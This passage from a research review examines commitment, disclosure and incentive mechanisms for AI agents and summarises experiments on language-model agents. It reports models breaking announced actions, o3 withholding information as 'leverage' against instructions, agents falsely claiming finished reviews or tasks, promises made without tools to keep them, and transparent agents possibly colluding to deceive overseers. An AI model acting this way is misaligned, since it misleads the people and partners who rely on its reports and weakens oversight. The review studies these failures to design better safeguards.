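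A strong country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 keeps them out and the countries fight. Both would gain if country 2 could admit inspectors only when country 1 was already bound not to attack and to offer 0.8. Country 2 would get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, and country 1 would get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

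### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton turn this into a general model. Each agent learns its type and submits a device that determines both its action and which other agents may see its type. The devices can depend on one another, so an agent can reveal its type only to those that have bound themselves to an agreed policy. In the equilibrium they construct, the agents proceed as follows:

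- If every agent submits the agreed device, all of them disclose their types to one another and carry out the plan agreed for those types.
- If one agent submits a different device, the others share their types among themselves, keep them from that agent, and punish it.

The theorem states that agents can sustain a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if some joint policy produces it and, for every agent j and every type tⱼ,

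xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(t₋ⱼ))].

Here xⱼ is agent j's agreed payoff, and the maximum is over the actions aⱼ open to j. The other agents know one another's types t₋ⱼ and punish j with the policy τ₋ⱼ. Agent j does not know these types, so E is j's average over them. Every type of every agent must expect at least as much from the agreement as from its best response to the punishment.

The conditions no longer include incentive compatibility. In the trading example, the buyer and seller could prove their values, trade in all three worthwhile cases and split the gain. A seller whose value is 0 would like to claim 80, but it cannot prove a false value. If it withholds its true value, the buyer's device blocks the trade.

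The theorem covers both honest reports and obedient actions, but it relies on strong assumptions. Disclosure must be verifiable, so an agent whose type includes a success probability of 0.8, for example, needs a way to prove that number. The devices must be visible and binding. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and they need a random signal that they all trust. Verification rules out false reports and binding devices rule out disobedience, whereas the mechanisms with payments had to give agents a reason to avoid both. The equilibrium deters only agents that deviate alone, so it offers no protection against collusion.

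DiGiovanni and Clifton then replace the abstract devices with programs that simulate one another. To stop the number of simulations from growing without end, a shared random signal tells all the programs at one level to cooperate outright at the same time. The signal does not reveal which level a program is on, because a program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real interaction. The most an agent can gain by deviating is

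ū·((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. For ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of ū.

### What a program cannot bind

A program can move money, open a file or run a computation. It can send an instruction to deliver a crate, but it cannot ensure that the crate arrives. An escrow program needs someone to report whether the crate arrived, and that report can be false.

The theorems assume that everyone knows which actions each agent can take, so no agent can commit to an impossible one. In a market, two agents may run identical programs when only one has the password or lorry the program needs, and comparing the programs' text would not reveal the difference. An agent can also make commitments that it could keep individually but not together. If it signs two assurance contracts for the same hour of machine time and both take effect, it will have to break one.

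An agent may also disclose a program other than the one that controls it, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. In the escrow example, suppose agent 2 shows agent 1 a program that performs the second action. Agent 1 must first spend 8, and it gains 8.5 after paying the price only if that program really runs. It should therefore go ahead only if it is at least 94% sure the program will run. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before it opens itself to inspection. Systems built by machine learning may also be too opaque for others to read their commitments.

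Disclosing a program can expose private information too. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

Duclaux and colleagues consider full transparency a strong assumption, so they model agents that know only part of what the others will do. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency supported more cooperation. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, since AI agents that can read one another could also agree to deceive the people who oversee them.

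### Commitments made too early

An agent may gain by committing first. In the dispute over the machine, agent 1 could irrevocably announce that it will fight unless it gets the machine 80% of the time. Agent 2 would expect 2 from either accepting or fighting, so it has no reason to resist. But if both agents make this announcement before seeing the other's, they fight and get 2 each instead of the 5 each they could have had from a fair draw.

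Automatic commitments are also hard to correct. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly triggered mistaken nuclear launches. A clause that lets agents revise a commitment when circumstances change would reduce this danger, but an agent that wants to default on the commitment could also use the clause to escape it.

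## Experiments on whether language-model agents do what they announce

The agents in Winter's example would both work if each could believe the other's announcement, but game theory gives little reason to believe cheap talk. Language models might be more reliable than the agents in the theory because developers train them to be honest, or less reliable because they can lose track of what they promised. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language models keep their word when nothing forces them to.

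### Announcements chosen by the experimenters

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from six companies on six standard games with groups of three, four and five players, for a total of 162 combinations of model, game and group size. In each test, they gave one model the rules, told it what it and the other players had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked what it would actually do. The model had not chosen its announcement, the other players were hypothetical, and there was no penalty for departing from the announcement. This design let the experimenters put every model through the same situations.

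On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

A useful baseline for these rates is an imaginary agent that looks at the others' announcements, picks the action it likes best, and ignores its own announcement. Its choice will differ from its announcement half the time when there are two possible actions, and five-sixths of the time when there are six. The table compares this agent with three of the models in groups of three players.

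| Game | What each player chooses | Agent that ignores its own announcement | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to do a job that somebody must do | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
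| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take, from 0 to 5 | 83% | 83% | 52% | 42% |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to give to a shared pool | 83% | 83% | 42% | 0% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make, from 0 to 5 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 3% |

GPT-5-mini's rates are the same as the imaginary agent's in every game. That agent averages 66.7% over the six games, ten points above the nine models' average. The announcements therefore had some influence on most models, but not much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in every El Farol case with three players, even though this lowered its payoff half the time.

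The 56.6% therefore does not measure how often models break promises they choose themselves. An agent that chooses its announcements can avoid breaking them by announcing what it already intends to do. Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well, but establishing this would take a different experiment. They also did not test people on the same cases, so the figure cannot show whether the models are less reliable than humans.

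### Which broken announcements do harm

In Weakest Link, each player receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If every player makes an effort of 5, each gets 5. If one player instead makes no effort, each of the others gets −10. Of the six games, Weakest Link is therefore the closest to a joint plan that needs every agent.

GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of Weakest Link cases, and every departure raised its own payoff without harming the group. For example, suppose a model has announced an effort of 5, but the lowest effort the others have announced is 2. Following through would give it a payoff of 6 − 10 = −4. Reducing its effort to 2 would give it a payoff of 2 without lowering anyone else's, because the group's lowest effort is 2 either way. If it had announced 0, raising its effort to 2 would benefit everybody.

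Shi and colleagues therefore sort departures by their effects, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The last column gives the average rate at which models made each type of departure when the game allowed it.

| Type of departure | Agent's own payoff | Result for the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Same or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
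| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse | 19.3% |

The selfish departures come mostly from Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent can gain only at the group's expense. In Public Goods, the experimenters multiply the tokens in the pool by 1.5 and divide them equally. With five players, each token an agent contributes returns only 0.3 to that agent and 1.5 to the group as a whole. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B departed in 83% of these cases, always selfishly, as an agent that never contributed would.

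A departure from an announced action can be harmless when one agent makes it but disastrous when several do so at once. In the three-player Tragedy of the Commons, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything if the players take more than 9 fish in total. Suppose each player has announced a catch of 2. If one of them takes 5 instead, the total is exactly 9, and the classification counts this as win-win. But if all three take 5, the total is 15 and nobody gets anything. A test with one real agent and hypothetical partners cannot detect this danger.

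### What the models wrote about it

Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to classify the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. About half of these texts never mentioned the announcement. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Fewer than 5% were classified as using explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise", and about 12% as containing strategic reasoning, for example that other players might also deviate. The results differed widely between models, with 83% of GPT-5-mini's texts not mentioning the announcement, compared with 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

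The paper concludes that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. The evidence is limited, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter their models' reasoning before releasing it. A model's reasoning may also omit any mention of a promise because the model never made one. Whatever the cause, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for admissions of deceit would miss most broken announcements, while one that compares announcements with actions would catch them all if it can observe the actions.

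### Announcements the agents make themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After each round, they learned what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent saw the ratings it had received when it made its next plan. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick, and the table shows results for groups in which all five used the same model.

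| Model | Weakest Link: announcements broken | Weakest Link: average payoff | Diner's Dilemma: announcements broken | Diner's Dilemma: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 5.00 | 26.7% | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 0.62 | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 25.0% | 2.44 | 98.4% | 2.99 |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. No contract, deposit or penalty bound these agents, so a plan that needs every agent can succeed with non-binding announcements alone. This is easier in Weakest Link than in many joint plans, because an agent gains nothing by shirking if it believes the others will work.

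GPT-5.2 kept about 85% of its announcements in the same game but earned almost nothing. Llama broke more announcements and earned about four times as much. No GPT-5.2 agent ever earned more than 3 in a round, so the lowest effort in the group never rose above 3. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round and at most 19% in any later round, but their payoffs barely improved. This suggests that they mostly announced low efforts and then delivered them. Any effort level is an equilibrium in Weakest Link if everybody chooses it, so honest agents can settle on a bad one, like the agents in Winter's example who both shirk.

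In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 to the shared bill, of which that diner pays only 1.2. Each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group almost as well off as it could be. However, a partner that had prepared for the orders they announced would still have been unprepared for the orders they placed.

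Greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. Its average payoff ended at 5.03, close to the 5 each agent gets when nobody contributes, so by then the agents were mostly announcing truthfully that they would contribute nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 went from breaking 100% of its announcements to breaking 8%, and its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 when everyone contributes everything.

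In the repeated games, whole groups of agents also lost out when many broke their announcements at once. In the first round of the Tragedy of the Commons, Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke 95% of their announcements and they all got nothing. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, no Claude or Llama agent volunteered in any of the 20 runs, so all of them suffered the loss that a single volunteer would have prevented.

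When agents broke an announcement, they had usually written a private plan to do so. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had nearly always written beforehand that it would announce one thing and do another. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed such a plan. The model generated these plans on request, and they may not reveal what determined its choice. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

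In both studies, the agents' payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, and the worst consequence of breaking an announcement was a lower trust rating for the remaining rounds. The results therefore describe behaviour without enforcement. Experiments that add contracts and fines would be needed to show how large a penalty would change that behaviour and whether the models would respond to penalties as the theorems assume.

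### Groups that mix models

Agents in real markets will run on different models. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the Diner's Dilemma, Llama was at a disadvantage. The table gives average payoffs for groups of five in which the agent that announced first ran on a different model from the other four.

| Group | Single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama agent, four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
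| One Llama agent, four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude agent, four GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama's disadvantage appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Announcing last, after seeing the other agents' announcements, did not help it. Among GPT-5.2 agents, its average fell further, to 0.23.

The paper attributes Llama's losses to its treating announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Llama would then order the cheap dish when the others announced cheap orders, and end up helping to pay for their expensive ones. However, agents in the all-Llama groups ordered the cheap dish even though everyone around them was announcing expensive orders, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A general tendency to order the cheap dish would also produce the losses. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the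 payoffs in the table imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to announce their actions truthfully when they played together. In the first round, about nine in ten of their announcements were false. By the fourth, both announced the expensive orders they were placing, and their trust in each other later rose to about 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout because both kept ordering the expensive dish. A reputation system based on kept announcements would rate these agents highly, although they never cooperated.

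A gap in payoffs also does not prove that one agent exploited another. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 per round, while the four Llama agents in its group earned about 0.04 each. But Llama agents earn about the same in an all-Llama group because they almost always stay at home, so Claude took a seat that would otherwise have stayed empty.

In Weakest Link, the whole group tends to share the result. One GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents lowered the average payoff from 5.00 to about 3.8 when it announced first and to about 4.8 when it announced last. One Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents could do little to raise the group's effort and earned 1.45 or 0.78 depending on its position.

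These differences make it hard for a centre to estimate an agent's reliability from its past behaviour. Across the six games, Llama broke between 10% and 99% of its announcements, and Claude between 0% and 62%. An agent's record on one kind of task, or with one set of partners, may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In most of these games, an agent can sometimes gain by breaking its word. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten agents running on the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces at no cost, and a sender kept its own copy. The experimenters told the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total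 revenue. But an agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it completed itself, so helping others neither raised nor lowered it.

A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed about 204 tasks. To find out why the language models did worse, the experimenters ran two variations of the experiment. In one, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows output as a percentage of the simple program's.

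| Model | Ordinary run | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks well once it had the information, so its low score in ordinary runs came mainly from agents not sending one another the information they needed. Its private notes support this explanation, since 39% contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. None of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 contained such plans. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no trading and o3 had nothing to gain from bargaining.

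The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In ordinary runs it sent truthful answers to about 95% of requests, but its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. If o3-mini were consistently unwilling to share, it would have withheld answers in both conditions, so the automatic requests may have changed its behaviour. All eight models in the study date from 2025, and the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

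The finding about o3 matters for mechanism design because obedience counts as an equilibrium in the theorems as long as an agent gains nothing by disobeying. o3 had nothing to gain by disobeying, yet it often did not follow its instructions. A small reward for obedience is safer. When Yadav and colleagues gave the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece it shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of what the simple program achieved.

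### Who can call off a promise

An agent may also fail to deliver because someone told it that it no longer had to. Only the creditor, or someone authorized by the creditor or by the rules governing the commitment, can release the debtor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow this rule.

In a simulated company chat, a staff member called Alice asks an AI assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Other messages follow, and in most versions somebody cancels the request. Later, a notice arrives that the agenda is final. The experimenters used eight kinds of task and varied who cancelled and how. They tested six models, including gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol from the GPT-6 generation. As in the one-shot games, the experimenters wrote the promise themselves, but these agents also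 had to remember it while they dealt with other messages.

Some smaller models carried out promises that no longer applied. After Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room or did the equivalent task in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the notice arrived a few messages later.

Two larger models had the opposite problem. When a colleague with no authority over the promise told them directly to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B failed to carry it out in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, mostly without asking Alice. Obedience to the colleague explains only part of this, since the two models also failed to carry out 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. One reason is that the request in one kind of task left out the text to be posted, so these models asked for it instead of posting.

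Most models also let the wrong person reverse a cancellation. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

In a market, a competitor could exploit this weakness. If agent 2 has promised agent 1 that it will perform the second action of a plan, a third agent might stop agent 2 with a single message. Agent 2 would gain nothing from breaking its promise, so a penalty that only offsets the gain from refusing would not address the cause.

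Wei and colleagues found that the two errors need different remedies. A paragraph of instructions about who may cancel, and about checking with Alice when anyone else tries to, greatly reduced wrongful cancellations. It raised gpt-6.1-sol's share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81%. But the smaller models still acted on promises that Alice had cancelled. To prevent this, the agents needed a ledger in which they recorded each promise and every change to its status. In tests without the instructions, keeping a ledger reduced Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 67% to 6%.

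The ledger alone made wrongful cancellations more common, because agents recorded them as valid and then acted on the record. Agents with both the ledger and the instructions did best. With both, gpt-6-luna gave fully correct responses 83% of the time, up from 49% with the instructions alone. A shared record of commitments, such as the software log that Zhu and colleagues used in Minecraft, would therefore need to include who may release each commitment as well as what the debtor owes.

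## Experiments on whether agents know what they can deliver

Porter and colleagues' mechanism pays agents for success, which gives them a reason to report their success probability honestly. But an honest report can still be wrong if the agent misjudges what it can do. Researchers have tested for such errors by comparing what language-model agents promise, predict and report with what their software can do and what they did.

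### Promises that no tool can keep

A chatbot that runs only when its user sends a message cannot send a reminder the next morning unless it has a scheduling tool. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models promise such follow-ups anyway. They compiled 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder, a callback, or a message when a software build finishes. Each model answered them in five setups: with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and with the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a lasting memory, or a ticket system that passes work to human staff. In half of the tests, the prompt also described what the agent could do after replying.

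Another model first extracted the promise from the reply without access to the setup. Fixed rules then compared the promise with the agent's tools to decide whether it was possible. A promise was impossible if no tool could perform the action, if the action fell at a time when the agent wasn't running and nothing could restart it, or if somebody else had to act and the agent couldn't assign them work. A language model decided only the cases that the rules couldn't settle. The study counted three kinds of failure.

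| Failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty commitment | "I'll remind you at 9", from an agent with no scheduler | Any way to do it |
| Unanchored promise | The same promise from an agent that has a scheduler but doesn't call it | The tool call that would make the promise real |
| False claim of completion | "Reminder set", when no tool call set one | The action itself |

If an agent makes an empty commitment in a joint plan, the centre would have to reassign the work to another agent, whereas an unanchored promise needs only the missing tool call. A false claim of completion can do the most damage, because the next agent may start using resources on its own part.

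Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no description of their situation. Most of these failures were empty commitments, but 8.7% of replies claimed an action that never happened. When the models had a scheduler, the failure rate fell to 14.8%. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models still didn't call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

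OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools because it usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. However, it also judged every reply in the study, including its own, and ran at different settings from the other models.

Tang and colleagues checked the automatic labels against 400 labels that two people gave to 300 replies. The checker caught 92% of the failures that the people found, but they judged that 31% of the replies it flagged were not failures. If all such false alarms count as successes, the 45.9% figure drops, but is still at least 31.5%. The failure rate also depends on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and without tools these failed about twice as often as requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands (51.7% against 26.2%).

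### Three fixes and their side effects

The simplest fix adds a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent runs only when the user writes. The second, a *capability card*, adds instructions, including which tool to call and not to promise anything the agent has not scheduled. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that the checker flags. The table gives failure rates for the four open-weight models and the change in how often they refused requests they could have carried out.

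| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The facts help only where the right answer is to decline. The card removes most failures when models have no tools, but it also makes them refuse reminders they could have set. Rewriting has the best results in the table, partly because the same checker flags the replies and scores the results. Rewriting never adds a missing tool call, so the original agent still doesn't set the reminder, but the user learns that there will be no reminder, and a centre could use that information to find another agent.

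### Forecasts made before the work

An agent with the right tools may still fail, so the centre also needs a forecast of whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate, before trying, their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate.

Later studies used longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let models read the code for 100 difficult software repairs and then asked them how likely an agent running the same model was to succeed. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) collected forecasts for 93 easier repairs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures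 in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Of these, 87 were valid test cases.

| Tasks | Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult repairs (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Easier repairs (Fradkin and Krishnan) | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% |
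| | GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% |
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Most of the errors are overestimates, but GPT-5.2 was too pessimistic about the easier repairs. The models seem to adjust their forecasts too little for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast was 13 points higher for the easier repairs than for the harder ones, while its success rate was 54 points higher, although the two studies also used different software and prompts. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one study of command-line tasks, where all the models gave lower forecasts for the harder of two task sets, but their success rates fell by more.

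The conjectures are an extreme case because the model picked them itself. If an agent's forecasts contain errors, it will pick many tasks for which it overestimates its chance of success. The same happens in any market where agents volunteer for work.

Forecasts that are far too high can still help the centre choose between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. This is weak evidence because there were only nine successes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing.

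Starting the work does not reliably correct agents' overconfidence. Halfway through long tasks, the agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but they succeeded 31% of the time. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more overconfident as they worked.

Ramchurn and colleagues' mechanism would collect other agents' opinions, but these can contain the same error. When Gemini reviewed 25 of GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs, it gave them an average 91% chance of success. In 87% of cases, all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Averaging opinions cancels out errors in different directions, but these errors were mostly in the same direction.

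### How wrong forecasts distort an auction

Fradkin and Krishnan turned their forecasts into bids. An agent bids the payment for success at which it expects to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = (computing cost + 2(1 − p)) / p,

where p is its forecast. It gets the job if a random reserve price between $0 and $1 is higher than its bid, and is then paid that price for success.

Ignoring computing costs, an agent that forecasts a 93% chance of success bids about $0.15, and one that forecasts 63% bids about $1.16, which is more than the buyer will pay. At their actual success rate of 81%, both should bid about $0.48. In the simulation, which used a separate forecast for each task, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally reliable. Underconfidence therefore also harms the centre, which loses a capable agent.

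Giving each model a summary of its record on the other tasks raised the six models' average forecast from 73% to 81%, close to the actual 79%. But average profit hardly changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The summary did more to correct the average forecast than to help models predict which tasks they would fail.

The centre can also correct the forecasts itself. In *Agora* (2026), an auction that assigned tasks by the models' uncorrected confidence was less accurate than a strong baseline in four of five tests. After software adjusted the confidence scores to fit past results, the auction beat the baseline in all five.

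### Unfinished work reported as done

An agent that has finished a task should at least know what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with twelve models and five file-review tasks, such as a security audit. The files were few enough to fit in each model's working memory, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

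By this lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete ones, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The two rates combined ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers made the tasks laborious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

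In some tests, which resembled small joint plans, a main agent had to divide the review among subagents and combine their findings. More of these reviews were complete, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

Similar false claims occur in customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks, but in only 3% of the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that checking discourages false claims, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Language models that judged the transcripts did little better than chance at finding these false claims, because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A centre that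 uses such a judge to decide payments could therefore pay for tasks that the agents failed to complete.

An agent can make a false report without lying. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded them to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update did not change.

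### Truthful reports of mistaken beliefs

The proofs of truthfulness assume that an agent knows its type. If its true chance of success is q but it believes the chance is some higher number b, then reporting b is its best strategy as far as it can tell. The report passes every test of truthfulness and the agent obeys its instructions, but the plan still fails more often than the centre expects.

These errors multiply in a joint plan. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast on the difficult repairs was twice its success rate. If a plan needs three such repairs and they succeed independently, the centre expects the plan to work 34% of the time, but it works about 4% of the time. Each additional repair of this kind doubles the ratio of the expected success rate to the actual one.

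Correcting agents' forecasts, as the centre does in *Agora*, may give them a new reason to lie. In Porter and colleagues' auction for a task worth 100, contractor A has a cost of 30 and its rival offers a net value of 40. A believes its chance of success is 0.8, but the centre has learned to multiply A's reports by three quarters. If A reports honestly, the centre values it at 60 − 30 = 30 and hires the rival, so A loses an expected profit of 80 − 30 − 40 = 10. If A reports 0.95 instead, the centre values it at about 41 and hires it. An agent that trusted the centre's correction over its own belief would have no such motive. An audit avoids the problem because it measures ability directly, whatever the agent believes.

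### Whether a penalty can correct an honest mistake

Under a proper scoring rule, an overconfident agent's best report is its belief b, however large the payments, so a larger penalty for inaccuracy does not change what it reports. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise notes that its scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right accurately.

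A penalty for failure can still change which jobs the agent accepts. If success pays 1 and failure costs F, the agent should accept when

b ≥ F/(1 + F).

An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success turns the job down once the penalty F is above 2.3. F would have to be above 99 to turn away an agent that forecasts 99%, as Gemini did on average for the difficult repairs. A penalty that high would also turn away an agent that correctly forecasts 98%.

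Models do not always follow this rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and get 0 for not answering. Even at high penalties, the models almost never declined to answer, and their stated confidence hardly changed. When the researchers applied the rule to that stated confidence themselves, scores on the hardest questions improved for all ten models. However, the experiment used exam questions, and the penalty was only stated in the prompt.

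Failure changed some models' behaviour more than others'. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. The models' decisions roughly fitted their own forecasts of success, which were too high. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. The gain came mainly from greater caution, since Sonnet became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

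A penalty also gives an agent's owner a reason to pay for a review of the agent's work. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling a model to look for bugs in a finished repair, instead of asking whether it was correct, reduced the overestimate by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the change lowered the scores of good and bad repairs about equally, so it reduced the average overestimate without making bad repairs easier to identify.

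Penalties during training can change the forecasts themselves. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents for confidence that matched their results. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

False claims of completion should be easier to deter, because the agent's record usually contains the evidence against them. But training has not yet eliminated them. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

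## Experiments on incentives and protocols for language-model agents

Payments, penalties and binding commitments are supposed to work by changing what an agent gains, loses or can do. To test whether they work on language models, an experiment needs real models making the decisions, and each model needs an interest of its own that could lead it to deviate from the plan. Several experiments lack one of these. Some use simulated agents with preprogrammed responses to money. Others use real models that all share one goal, so none has a reason to default.

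### Truthful bids

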